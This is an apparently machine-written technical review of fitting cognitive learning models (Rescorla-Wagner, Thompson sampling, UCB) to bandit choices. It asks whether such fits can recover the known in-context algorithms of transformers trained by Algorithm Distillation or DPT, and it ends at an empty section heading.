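# Testing cognitive-model fitting on transformers trained to run known algorithms

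## Fitted learning models and transformers that learn in context

Psychologists and neuroscientists often study learning by giving a person or an animal a series of choices, some of which earn a reward, and then fitting mathematical models to those choices. In this method, called behavioral fitting, the researcher lists candidate learning models and selects the model and parameter values that best predict the recorded choices. Researchers often then treat the winning model as a description of the algorithm behind the choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) lists some uses of a fitted model: comparing the parameters of patients with those of healthy people, measuring the effects of drugs, and searching brain recordings for the hidden quantities that the model computes. Researchers now also fit similar models to the choices of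 language models.

These uses all leave open whether a fitted model that predicts an agent's choices well has captured the agent's algorithm. This is very hard to check in people and animals, because nobody has a separate record of the algorithm to compare with the fit. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, may offer a way to check, because researchers have trained some of them to imitate a known learning algorithm or to meet an objective whose ideal solution is a known algorithm. One could fit the usual models to such a network's choices and compare the best-fitting model with the algorithm that the training should have produced. No published study appears to have carried out this whole test, so a forecast of its outcome has to combine evidence from several lines of work.

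### The bandit task and four rules for choosing

Much of this research uses the multi-armed bandit, a task named after a row of slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the basic version, in which an agent picks one of K options in each of T rounds and receives a reward from a distribution that depends only on that option. The agent doesn't know the distributions and never sees what the other options would have paid. It therefore has to explore, by trying options to learn about them, and exploit, by taking the option that looks best so far. Wilson and Collins use a version with two machines that pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 over 1,000 trials.

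In the example used to compare the rules that follow, option A has paid out on 6 of 10 tries and option B on 1 of 2.

The Rescorla-Wagner model keeps a value Q for each option. After the agent chooses an option and receives reward r, the value of that option moves toward the reward:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a reward of 1 moves a value of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The order of outcomes affects the value because recent outcomes weigh more. Starting from 0.5, a win followed by a loss leaves the value at 0.495, while a loss followed by a win leaves it at 0.505.

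Values alone do not determine a choice, so the model needs a choice rule too. The usual one is softmax, which for two options gives

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_A}}{e^{\beta Q_A} + e^{\beta Q_B}}$$

The parameter β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the higher-valued option more reliably. If option A has a value of 0.6, the other option has a value of 0.5, and β is 5, then p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. The formula uses the options' values but not how often the agent has tried each one. Early research suggested that people choose in roughly this way, but *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* cites later studies in which people also used their uncertainty about the options to guide their choices.

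Thompson sampling builds uncertainty into the choice itself. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain the rule for rewards that are simply wins and losses. The agent holds a probability distribution over each option's success rate, in this case a beta distribution with two parameters. If every success rate is equally plausible at the start, both parameters begin at 1. Each win adds 1 to the first parameter and each loss adds 1 to the second:

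$$\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + \text{wins}_k,\; 1 + \text{losses}_k)$$

The agent draws one success rate at random from each option's distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each option with the probability that the option is best, given the data so far. In the example, A has the distribution Beta(7, 5) and B has Beta(2, 2), so A's draw is higher with probability 8/13, or about 0.62.

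Russo and colleagues illustrate how Thompson sampling explores, using three options that have won 600 of 1,000 tries, 400 of 1,000, and 2 of 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never chooses the option known to be worse, but fairly often chooses the one that has hardly been tried.

For a fit, a formula for the choice probability is more convenient than a sampling procedure. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives one for two options whose distributions are normal. Without that study's extra scaling parameter it reads

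$$p(A) = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_A - Q_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Q is now the estimated mean reward, σ the uncertainty about it, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The greater the total uncertainty, the closer the choice comes to a coin flip.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) uses uncertainty without any randomness. It tries each option once and thereafter picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for being little tried. In the form that Cesa-Bianchi presents in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, the agent picks the option with the largest

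$$\bar{x}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}}$$

where x̄ is the option's average reward, n the number of times the agent has tried it, and t the number of plays so far. In the example t is 12. Option A scores 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08, so UCB picks B. The bonus has this shape for a statistical reason. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it is a limit that the error in the average will very probably not exceed, so the sum is a plausible ceiling on the option's true worth. The constants vary between versions, which means that "UCB" names a family of rules rather than one exact formula.

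The table gives the probability of choosing A under each rule, first for the example and then for a longer history with the same averages. All the figures are calculated from the formulas above.

| Rule | A won 6 of 10, B won 1 of 2 | A won 60 of 100, B won 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, values 0.6 and 0.5, β = 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| UCB | 0 | 1 |

Softmax and Thompson sampling are practically indistinguishable in the short history but differ widely in the long one. A researcher with only data like those in the first column could not tell the two apart, no matter how many choices the data included.

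### How a standard fit proceeds

The researcher begins with a candidate set, the list of models to compare. Each model assigns a probability to every choice in the record, given the choices and rewards that came before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record under that model. In practice researchers add up logarithms instead, since a product of a thousand small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

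$$LL = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(c_t \mid \text{choices and rewards before } t, \text{ parameters})$$

Suppose an agent chooses A and wins, chooses A again and loses, and then chooses B. A Rescorla-Wagner model with a softmax choice rule, both values starting at 0, learning rate α = 0.1 and inverse temperature β = 5 gives these choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.39. Their product is 0.121, for a log-likelihood of −2.11. With α = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.92 and 0.22, and the log-likelihood falls to −2.27, so the lower learning rate fits these three choices better. Estimating the parameters means searching for the values of α and β with the highest log-likelihood.

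In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) prove that this search problem is not convex for a broad class of these models, so a search that only climbs from its starting point is not guaranteed to reach the best values. Wilson and Collins advise running the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result. Fitting is also difficult for deterministic rules such as plain UCB, which assigns probability 0 to every option but the top one (ties aside). A single departure from the rule sends its log-likelihood to minus infinity, so the researcher has to add some randomness to UCB's choices to give it a fair chance in a fit.

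Once every model has its best parameters, the researcher compares them. Log-likelihood alone would favor the models with the most parameters, since extra parameters can nearly always absorb some of the noise in the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty:

$$BIC = -2\,LL + k \ln T$$

Here LL is the highest log-likelihood the model reached, k is its number of parameters and T is the number of choices. The model with the lowest score is selected. With 1,000 choices, each parameter adds ln 1000, or about 6.9 points, to the score. Wilson and Collins's candidate set includes the two-parameter Rescorla-Wagner model and a four-parameter version that also tends to repeat past choices. To beat the simpler model, the larger one must raise the log-likelihood by more than 6.9.

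Model comparison ranks only the models on the list. Wilson and Collins call this limit "the elephant in the room", because infinitely many other models never entered the comparison. If none of the candidates produced the choices, which statisticians call misspecification, the procedure still selects one and estimates its parameters.

### Checking the procedure on simulated choices

Researchers can test the fitting procedure on data they generated themselves. In parameter recovery, they simulate choices from a model with known parameter values, fit the same model to those choices, and check whether the fit returns the original values.

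Fitting may fail to recover β even when the code is correct. If two options have values of 0.8 and 0.2, softmax picks the better one 99.75% of the time at β = 10 and almost always at β = 20. Over 1,000 trials, the two settings differ by only two or three choices, which is far too few to estimate β precisely.

Model recovery applies the same idea to model comparison. The researcher simulates choices from every candidate model, fits all the models to each simulated record, and counts how often each one is selected. The counts go into a confusion matrix, where rows are the models that generated the data and columns are the models selected. If recovery is perfect, every count falls on the diagonal.

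A model can have a perfect row in the matrix and still win often on data from other models. Suppose model M wins on all the data it produced, but also on half the data from model N. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, a win for M means only a two-in-three chance that M produced the data. Wilson and Collins recommend reporting these reversed probabilities too, in what they call an inversion matrix. They also warn that recovery is a best case, because the true model is always among the candidates, whereas a mind is probably more complicated than any model a researcher could write down.

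### Transformers that learn with fixed weights

A neural network ordinarily learns by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A trained transformer can also adapt while its weights stay fixed, if its input contains a record of what has happened so far. This is called in-context learning. In a bandit task, the record lists past actions and rewards. As it grows, the network's action probabilities change, and its choices can improve. The rule the network uses to turn a history into its next choice is its in-context algorithm.

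Two training methods aim to make a transformer run a particular algorithm in context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, Algorithm Distillation (AD). In AD, a source algorithm such as UCB learns many separate tasks, and a transformer then trains on the saved histories by predicting each action from what came before. The source algorithm improves over each history, so the transformer should have to reproduce that improvement to predict the actions well.

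*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained on many sampled tasks to predict each task's best action from a record of interactions with that task. In a new task, DPT samples an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the record and predicts again. Under idealized assumptions, this procedure is equivalent to posterior sampling, which generalizes Thompson sampling.

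Each method thus has an intended algorithm, which the training data or the objective should produce. This is the source algorithm for AD and posterior sampling for DPT.

### What it means for a fit to be right

A fitted model might correctly describe an agent's choice probabilities, the update rule that produces them, or the internal computation that carries out the rule. Getting one right does not guarantee getting the next right.

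A model gets the choice probabilities right if its predictions match the agent's actual probabilities in the histories that the experiment produced. The likelihood measures only this match. For the short history in the table, a softmax model would get a Thompson sampler's choice probabilities right.

To be right about the update rule, a model must also correctly predict how each action and reward changes later choices, including in histories that the experiment never produced. The softmax model fails this test, since another 188 plays with the same averages leave its prediction at 0.62 while the Thompson sampler moves to 0.92. Wilson and Collins discuss a clearer case from work by Palminteri and colleagues, in which the data came from a simulated learner on a task where the good option turns bad partway through. A model that merely repeats past choices fitted these data better than one that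 repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The better-fitting model ignores reward, so when the researchers simulated it on the task, it could not follow the change. Simulating the best-fitting model with its fitted parameters and comparing its behavior with the agent's can expose such an error, which a ranking by fit does not show.

An agent's internal computation is the series of steps it carries out, and many different computations can implement the same update rule. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the step-by-step update of a close relative of the Rescorla-Wagner model as a weighted sum over all past rewards. The same can be done for the Rescorla-Wagner model itself by counting only the trials on which the agent chose the option in question. For example, suppose α = 0.1, the starting value is 0, and three such trials give rewards of 1, 0 and 1. An agent that updates a running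 value after each trial gets 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.181. An agent that instead stores the three rewards and computes 0.1 × (0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 1 × 1) also gets 0.181. With the same softmax, the two agents have identical choice probabilities after every possible history. A transformer receives the entire history as its input, so the weighted sum is at least as natural a candidate for its internal computation as the running value.

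"Algorithm" can mean either the rule or the computation that carries it out. Laskin and colleagues use it for any mapping from a long history to action probabilities, and by that definition the two agents run the same algorithm. The agents run different algorithms in the stricter sense, which a neuroscientist needs when searching a brain recording for the running value.

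## The view that fitting can identify a learning algorithm

Researchers who fit learning models to choices know that a good fit alone proves little. They therefore write rival accounts of learning as equations, use simulation to find a task on which the accounts predict different choices, and check that the fitting procedure selects the right account when they already know the answer. If it does, and one account then clearly outperforms the others on real data, they have good reason to prefer its update rule. Wilson and Collins call models used this way "algorithmic hypotheses".

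### Choosing a task that separates the hypotheses

Wilson and Collins compare five models on their task with two slot machines. The first chooses at random. The second, noisy win-stay-lose-shift, repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, except that it sometimes chooses at random. The third is the Rescorla-Wagner model with softmax. The fourth, the choice kernel, ignores reward and tends to repeat whatever it has often chosen recently. The fifth combines the choice kernel with the Rescorla-Wagner model.

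Before recruiting participants, a researcher can simulate all five models and count how often each repeats a choice after a win and after a loss. A win-stay-lose-shift model that chooses at random on 5% of trials repeats its choice 97.5% of the time after a win and 2.5% of the time after a loss. An unbiased random model repeats 50% of the time in both cases, and the choice kernel's tendency to repeat does not depend on the last reward. Counting the same repeats in real choices could therefore rule out some models before any fitting. If the simulated models look alike on such measures, Wilson and Collins advise trying to design a better experiment. They also warn against including weak rivals just to make a favored model look good.

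### Recovering known parameters and models

To test whether fitting returns meaningful parameters on this task, Wilson and Collins ran 1,000 simulations of the Rescorla-Wagner model, of 1,000 trials each, and fitted the model to the simulated choices. For each simulation they drew a learning rate uniformly from 0 to 1 and an inverse temperature from an exponential distribution. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values. Agreement for the inverse temperature was best between 1 and 10, and the learning rate estimates were also worse outside that range. Their warning that recovery is a best case applies here too.

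They then simulated each of the five models 100 times and fitted all five to every simulated record. When the simulated agents were fairly noisy, the procedure recovered the combined model only 30% of the time. Adding 1 to every inverse temperature made the choices less random and the models much easier to tell apart.

If the five models were equally likely beforehand, a win for the combined model meant a 97% chance that it had produced the data, despite its low recovery rate. This is probably because a four-parameter model seldom overcomes the BIC penalty by chance. The procedure always recovered the random model, but a win for that model meant only a 54% chance that it was the true one, since very noisy agents of other kinds can also look random.

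Duffin, Bland and colleagues (2014), in *Differential effects of reward and punishment in decision making under uncertainty*, ran the same kind of check for an experiment with people. On each trial a participant saw a red or a blue triangle, pressed one of two buttons, and won or lost ten points. A hidden rule linked the colors to the buttons. Following the rule won the points on about 83% of trials in some blocks and 73% in others, and in half the blocks the rule reversed every 30 trials.

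The researchers wanted to know whether people track the hidden rule or simply adjust values after each outcome. Their candidate set included four main models:

- Standard reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts values with one learning rate and one temperature, which is the inverse of β.
- The win-loss model (WL) works the same way but has separate learning rates and temperatures after wins and after losses.
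- The hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that one of two rules is in force and could switch at any time. After each outcome it updates the probability of each rule by Bayes' theorem.
- The volatility model (VOL) is also Bayesian, but it estimates how quickly the environment is changing as well.

Total reward could not have distinguished WL from HMM. When Duffin and colleagues gave each model the parameters that earned the most on this task, the two did not differ significantly in reward. But they predicted different choices from trial to trial, and fitting uses those differences.

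For the recovery test, the researchers chose parameters typical of their participants, simulated choices from each model, and fitted all four models to the results. The table shows how often the fit selected each model, in percent.

| Model that produced the choices | RL selected | WL selected | HMM selected | VOL selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| WL | 8.6 | 86.0 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
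| HMM | 18.8 | 1.6 | 78.5 | 1.1 |
| VOL | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 99.2 |

The biggest error is in the third row, where the fit assigned 18.8% of the HMM data to RL. Duffin and colleagues traced these cases to a single parameter setting, with a 0.49 probability of losing when following the current rule and a 0.35 probability that the rule switches. At this setting the model can learn almost nothing. Starting from even odds, one outcome raises the probability of the favored rule to 0.51, and allowing for a possible switch brings it back to 0.503. The simulated agent therefore chooses nearly at random, slightly favoring the choice supported by the last outcome. RL can produce the same choices with a learning rate of 1 and a high temperature. RL has two parameters and HMM has four, so RL gets the better BIC score.

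The fit had returned this setting's error probability, 0.49, for several real participants. When Duffin and colleagues tried to recover the HMM's parameters from choices simulated at this setting, the estimates covered the whole feasible range. So some people's choices came from a region where an HMM fit is uninformative.

But this error is unlikely to have affected the study's main result. WL fitted best for 24 of the 30 participants, and HMM was the runner-up for 23 of those 24. The table shows that WL very rarely fits best when HMM produced the data. If all four models are equally likely beforehand, the table implies a 98% chance that WL produced the data when it fits best, compared with 78% for RL.

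Duffin and colleagues also simulated WL with each participant's fitted parameters. When the rule paid off 83% of the time, people followed it on 82% of trials late in each 30-trial stretch, and the simulations followed it on 81%. With the less reliable feedback, both figures were 73%. They concluded that WL, which does not represent rule switches, described people's choices better than models that do. This is about as strong as evidence from a fit gets, because the result favors one update rule over specific alternatives and the error rates come from the same task. It still depends on one of the four models being close to the truth.

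### Testing strategies missing from the starting list

Two automated research systems from 2026 partly remove that dependence. In both, agents based on a large language model write candidate theories as short programs, design experiments to distinguish between them, and revise the theories that fail. The developers could therefore test whether a system finds a strategy that was not among its starting theories.

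In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a person sees two sequences of coin flips and picks the one that looks more random. The system started with simplified versions of four theories from the psychological literature. The researchers removed one theory, simulated answers from it, and let the system run three rounds of experiments, with five repetitions for each test. The best model the system found consistently came closer to the removed theory's answers than the best of the remaining theories did.

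Theories from the literature may be easy for a language model to recover because it may have read about them. Prystawski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four "alien" models that no psychologist would propose, such as one that rates a sequence as more random the longer its runs of identical flips. AUTO-PSYCH appeared to recover these even more accurately, perhaps because they are simple. Recovery was much less reliable without the system's inner loop, which repeatedly fits models to the data collected so far, looks for systematic errors, and proposes replacements.

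Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, AUTOCOG, in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. The task is to choose between two products that several experts have rated, given how accurate each expert is. The known strategies came from research on human decisions. Take-the-best follows the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently, tallying counts favorable ratings, and the weighted-additive strategy weights each rating by the expert's accuracy. In each test, they simulated choices from one strategy and gave AUTOCOG two others to start from.

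The researchers measured success as the mean squared difference between two theories' choice proportions on 24 pairs of products. The starting theories had an error of 0.066 relative to the true strategy, or a typical gap of about 26 percentage points. The better of AUTOCOG's two final theories had an error of 0.0025, or about 5 points. A second simulation of the true strategy had an error of 0.0006, and the difference between it and the better final theory was not statistically significant. Recovery got worse when they replaced three quarters of the simulated choices with coin flips, but the final theories' average error was still only 0.029.

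Jagadish and colleagues also tried six unconventional strategies. AUTOCOG recovered four of them within five cycles, including strict alternation between the options and a rule that follows the worst expert. They gave it 20 cycles for the other two, one that uses a single expert and one that goes against the majority. They count these as aligned with the true behavior too, but report errors of 0.14 and 0.21. A theory that predicted 50% for every pair could never have an error above 0.25, so the evidence that AUTOCOG recovered these two strategies is weak.

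Matching choices is also an easier goal than finding the mechanism. A second language model rated how similar the decision rule in each final theory was to the true rule, on a scale where 1 means the same rule and 0.5 means a recognizable variant. The average rating was 0.70 with noise-free choices and 0.53 at the highest noise level. These averages include the weaker of the two final theories in each run, so they understate the best result.

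AUTO-PSYCH ran into the same difficulty with human participants. Three independent runs began with the same theories, but two ended with models that compare a sequence to a mental prototype of randomness, and the third ended with a model based on Bayesian inference. The winning models still made similar predictions. With parameters fitted to the human data, the typical difference between any two models' predictions was at most about 9 percentage points.

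Both systems are thus evidence that a search can find candidates beyond its starting list. However, neither has been tested on a bandit task, where each choice depends on a growing history of rewards. AUTOCOG also scores its theories by simulating them over a range of parameters, so its success is only weak evidence about how a search would perform with the likelihood fits that are standard for learning models.

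### Fitting the choices of language models

By the same reasoning, researchers have fit learning models to language models. In an early example, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave five bandit tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The options came in fixed pairs or triplets, and after each choice the prompt listed the payoff of every option in the group. In a final test, the models chose between options in new pairings without feedback.

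The researchers wanted to know whether the language models judge a reward by its size or by how it compares with the other rewards on offer. Their equation for the subjective value of a reward x contains both possibilities:

$$v = (1 - \omega)\, x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\, x_{\text{rel}}$$

Here x_abs is the reward's position within the range of all rewards seen so far, and x_rel is its position within the range of the current trial. At ω = 0, only absolute size counts.

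For example, suppose rewards have ranged from $12 to $39. One option pays $18 and always appears next to an option that pays $15. Another pays $21 and always appears next to one that pays $24. With ω = 0.264, the $18 reward has a value of 0.736 × 0.22 + 0.264 × 1, or about 0.43, and the $21 reward has a value of 0.736 × 0.33 + 0.264 × 0, or about 0.25. In the final test, an agent with these values would tend to pick the $18 option over the $21 one, while an agent with ω = 0 would tend to do the opposite, so the task separates the hypotheses as the method requires.

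Hayes and colleagues fitted eight models, covering every combination of absolute or partly relative value, one or two learning rates, and one or two inverse temperatures. In four of the five tasks, BIC selected models with relative value more often than models without it. The average ω was 0.131 with a neutral prompt and 0.264, the value used in the example, when the prompt spelled out how the rewards compared. Learning rates were higher for outcomes that confirmed a choice than for outcomes that contradicted it, an asymmetry that Schubert and colleagues had also reported for Claude and a trained transformer. Hayes and colleagues present the modeling as a "mechanistic account" and conclude that a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm with relative values describes the behavior well.

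They checked the winning type of model against the learning curves and the choices in the final test. They also looked for signs of relative value in the last hidden layer of a different language model, Gemma 7B. With the prompt that spelled out the comparisons, 72% of the units tracked relative value, compared with 3% under the neutral prompt. This supports the idea that language models represent relative value, although Gemma was not among the models they fitted.

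Hayes and colleagues report no parameter recovery or model recovery, and their results suggest that both would have been useful. A model with purely absolute values and two learning rates reproduced part of the apparent preference for relative value, because an agent that gives less weight to bad news about its choices tends to stay with the better option in each pair. A confusion matrix would have shown how often data generated by one mechanism are better fit by the other. The fitted inverse temperature during training also averaged about 20, well above the range in which Wilson and Collins's estimates were most accurate. Wilson and Collins's result may not carry over to different tasks and pooled data, but only a recovery test on the tasks Hayes and colleagues used could show whether it does.

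Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, drew a stronger conclusion from a single cognitive model. They ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two-option bandits, with 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. In one version both options paid off 25% of the time, and in the other one paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%. The language models tended to settle on one option and stay with it. Under the strictest sampling settings, with two equally good options, DeepSeek chose the same option on at least 80% of trials in 97% of its runs.

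Wang and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Rescorla-Wagner model with softmax, in which each run has its own parameters, assumed to come from a shared distribution. When the options were equally good, the typical learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22. The inverse temperature was practically 5, the highest value the fit allowed. They write that the fit "revealed the underlying strategies", namely slow learning and nearly deterministic choice.

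They checked the fitted model by simulating choices from it and measuring how consistent the estimates were from run to run. The learning rate estimates were highly consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. They report no recovery test and fitted no rival model. They first describe the inverse temperature at the ceiling as a genuine feature of the language models. Later they acknowledge that it might reflect misspecification and suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices to the fitted model.

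A rough calculation suggests that misspecification is likely. When both options pay off 25% of the time, the value of an option that the agent keeps choosing stays near 0.25, while the value of an untried option stays at 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the Rescorla-Wagner model then repeats its choice with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.25), or about 0.78, so it switches on about 22% of trials. This is far more often than DeepSeek, which switched after only 3% of its losses under the strictest settings. A higher ceiling on the inverse temperature or a tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward could each account for the difference, but these are different mechanisms.

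### Simulated agents and trained networks

A recovery test would have made both language-model studies more convincing, but it would have shown only that fitting can distinguish between the candidates. Duffin et al. simulated choices from the same models they then fitted. Prystawski et al. and Jagadish et al. removed the true strategy from the starting list, but that strategy was still a short program of the kind their systems write.

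Fitting can give inaccurate parameter estimates even when the true model differs only slightly from the candidates. In another test, Wilson and Collins simulated Rescorla-Wagner agents that also preferred one side of the screen, and fitted them with and without a term for this preference. Leaving the term out made the estimates of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature much less accurate, although the rest of the model was correct.

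A trained transformer could depart from every candidate model in many ways at once, because its choice probabilities depend on many learned weights and need not follow any formula with two or four parameters. The usual confusion matrix has no row for such an agent. A researcher can add one only by fitting the candidates to the choices of a network whose algorithm is known independently of the fitting.

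## The view that training gives a transformer a known algorithm

Simulated agents make good test cases for fitting because a researcher wrote their learning rule. Nobody writes a trained transformer's rule, but training may determine it closely enough to make the transformer a good test case too. This view combines claims that need different evidence. A proof that some setting of the weights makes a transformer run an algorithm doesn't show that training leads to those weights. Even if training with unlimited data would lead to them, a particular network trained on limited data may run a different algorithm.

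How well researchers know the algorithm also varies. In Algorithm Distillation, they know which algorithm produced the training data. For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they have a theorem about the ideal result of training. For a few small networks, they have read the algorithm from the weights.

### Algorithm Distillation copies a learner's choices

Laskin and colleagues run the source algorithm on each training task until it has learned the task. They then train the transformer to predict the saved actions by minimizing

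$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here n indexes the tasks, a is the action the source algorithm took at time t, h is the history up to that point, and o is the source's current observation, which is empty in a bandit task. Apart from its sign, this expression is the log-likelihood of a behavioral fit in which the choices come from an algorithm instead of a person and the only candidate model is a transformer with roughly a million adjustable weights.

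The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the source's action frequencies given the transformer's input. UCB's choice depends only on past actions and rewards, so if the input includes the whole history of a bandit task, the best possible prediction is UCB's choice, except where UCB breaks ties at random.

The transformer can differ more from other source algorithms. Laskin and colleagues also used A3C and DQN, which train a neural network by trial and error. The network's next action depends on its current weights, which depend on a random starting point that the transformer isn't given, so the best prediction averages over the possibilities. The computation a transformer needs also grows with the square of its input length, so it trains on excerpts of the histories, which may omit early events that still affect the source.

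In a new task, the trained transformer starts with an empty record and fills it with its own actions and their results. The record keeps only a fixed number of recent steps.

Laskin and colleagues tested the method in four main settings. Except in the bandit, the agent attempts each task over many short episodes.

| Setting | Task | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial bandit | Choose among 10 options for 100 trials | UCB |
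| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, or 17 × 17 in a harder version | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid | A3C |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze, using images | DQN |

The transformer learned new tasks in all of them. The bandit result is the most relevant here. During training, the reward was under odd-numbered options 95% of the time, and in the test it was under even-numbered options 95% of the time. A network that had only memorized where rewards usually were in training would have done badly, but the transformer scored nearly as well as UCB.

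Further experiments support the idea that the transformer picks up a learning process. Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on the actions of agents that had already mastered their tasks, and it mostly failed to learn new tasks. The transformer learned nearly optimally only once the record covered two to four episodes. In Dark Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 possible tasks, networks trained on 18 or fewer showed no learning on new tasks, and the best networks were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

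None of these experiments compares the transformer's choices with the source's one by one, but the two clearly differ in how much data they needed. The transformer learned from less than A3C or DQN did. Both sources ran many copies in parallel and pooled their experience. Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately, so each history shows faster improvement than its own data could have produced. They got a similar speedup with one copy of A3C by keeping only every tenth episode, which shortened each history from 2,000 episodes to 200.

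This could mislead a researcher who treats the source as the right answer. Suppose the source is a Rescorla-Wagner model with a learning rate of 0.1, and an option always pays 1. Over ten trials, the option's value closes 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of its gap to 1. In a history that keeps only every tenth trial, the value seems to close 65% of the gap at each step. If a transformer copied this history perfectly, a correct fit would return a learning rate of about 0.65, and the researcher would wrongly count it as a failure to recover 0.1.

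Some training tricks also change the target. In the harder Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues used label smoothing, which mixes the source's action with a uniform distribution over all actions. With their setting of 0.2 and five actions, the best prediction gives every action a probability of at least 4%, whatever the source would do. They also hid 30% to 50% of the input at random during training. AD provides a clear intended algorithm only if the source uses nothing but the visible history and the researcher leaves the histories intact.

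### Predicting the best action leads to Thompson sampling

DPT learns from each task's best action, a*, instead of a learner's choices. Lee and colleagues can compute a* because they created the training tasks. The network has to predict it from the first j steps of a record D, for every j. In a bandit task, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{j} -\log M_\theta(a^\star \mid D_j)$$

where M is the probability that the network gives to an action. The objective doesn't mention exploration, but the ideal solution explores in exactly the way that Thompson sampling does.

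The earlier example with two options shows why. Suppose that all success rates are equally common among the training tasks. Many training examples will contain the same record, in which A won 6 of 10 tries and B won 1 of 2, but they come from different tasks. A is the better option in 8/13 of those tasks, or about 62%. The network can't tell them apart, so it has to give A the same probability q every time. Its average loss on these examples is

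$$-\frac{8}{13}\ln q - \frac{5}{13}\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 8/13, where it equals 0.67. A network that confidently gave A a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.95. The same reasoning applies to every record, so the ideal network gives each option the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Choosing at random with these probabilities is Thompson sampling. If the network instead always took its most probable action, as Lee and colleagues have it do when they give it a fixed record to work from, it would pick A every time.

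Lee and colleagues prove the general result for tasks with many states, where Thompson sampling becomes posterior sampling. Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The network's predictions exactly equal the ideal probabilities for every possible record.
- The actions in the training records depend only on what came earlier in the record, and not on hidden knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues call such records compliant.
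- The training distribution covers the possible inputs well enough for the ideal probabilities to exist.

The posterior sampler in the theorem also uses the distribution of training tasks as its prior. For tasks with several steps per episode, the proof covers a modified version of DPT that also takes its own earlier actions in the episode as input. In a bandit, the two versions are the same.

Compliance matters because the choice of actions can reveal which option is better. Suppose that whoever collected the records knew the better option and chose it 80% of the time. A record with ten tries of A and two of B would then be 4^8, or about 65,000, times as likely if A were better. The ideal network would be almost certain of A, and the wins and losses would have little effect on its prediction. Lee and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a second network on records biased toward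 the best action. Given fixed records, this network behaved like a pessimistic rule that avoids options with few tries, while the original network continued to resemble Thompson sampling.

If the records are compliant and cover the same possibilities, it doesn't matter for DPT which algorithm collected them. This is a major difference from AD, where the network should learn the collecting algorithm. Lee and colleagues demonstrated DPT's advantage with ten options whose average rewards all depended on the same two hidden features. The training records came from a Thompson sampler that treated the options as unrelated. DPT learned to use the connection between them, clearly outperformed the sampler, and performed nearly as well as a specialized algorithm that received the features in advance.

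The training tasks also determine how the ideal network responds to rewards. Suppose it has trained on normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in Lee and colleagues' main bandit experiment, and then faces options that either win or lose. It will treat each win as a reward of 1 with that standard deviation, although wins and losses at a success rate near 0.5 have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If option A has won 60 of 100 tries and option B has won 50, the ideal network chooses A with a probability of about 0.99, whereas Thompson sampling with beta distributions gives 0.92. A researcher who used the beta version as the known answer would therefore test for the wrong rule, even if training had worked perfectly.

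The most demanding assumption is that the predictions are exact. Lee and colleagues support it with a bound on the average squared error, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. But the average error over training records can be small even when the error on a rare record is large. The theorem identifies the intended algorithm, but researchers can only find out how closely a trained network follows it by measuring.

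### Lee and colleagues' bandit experiment

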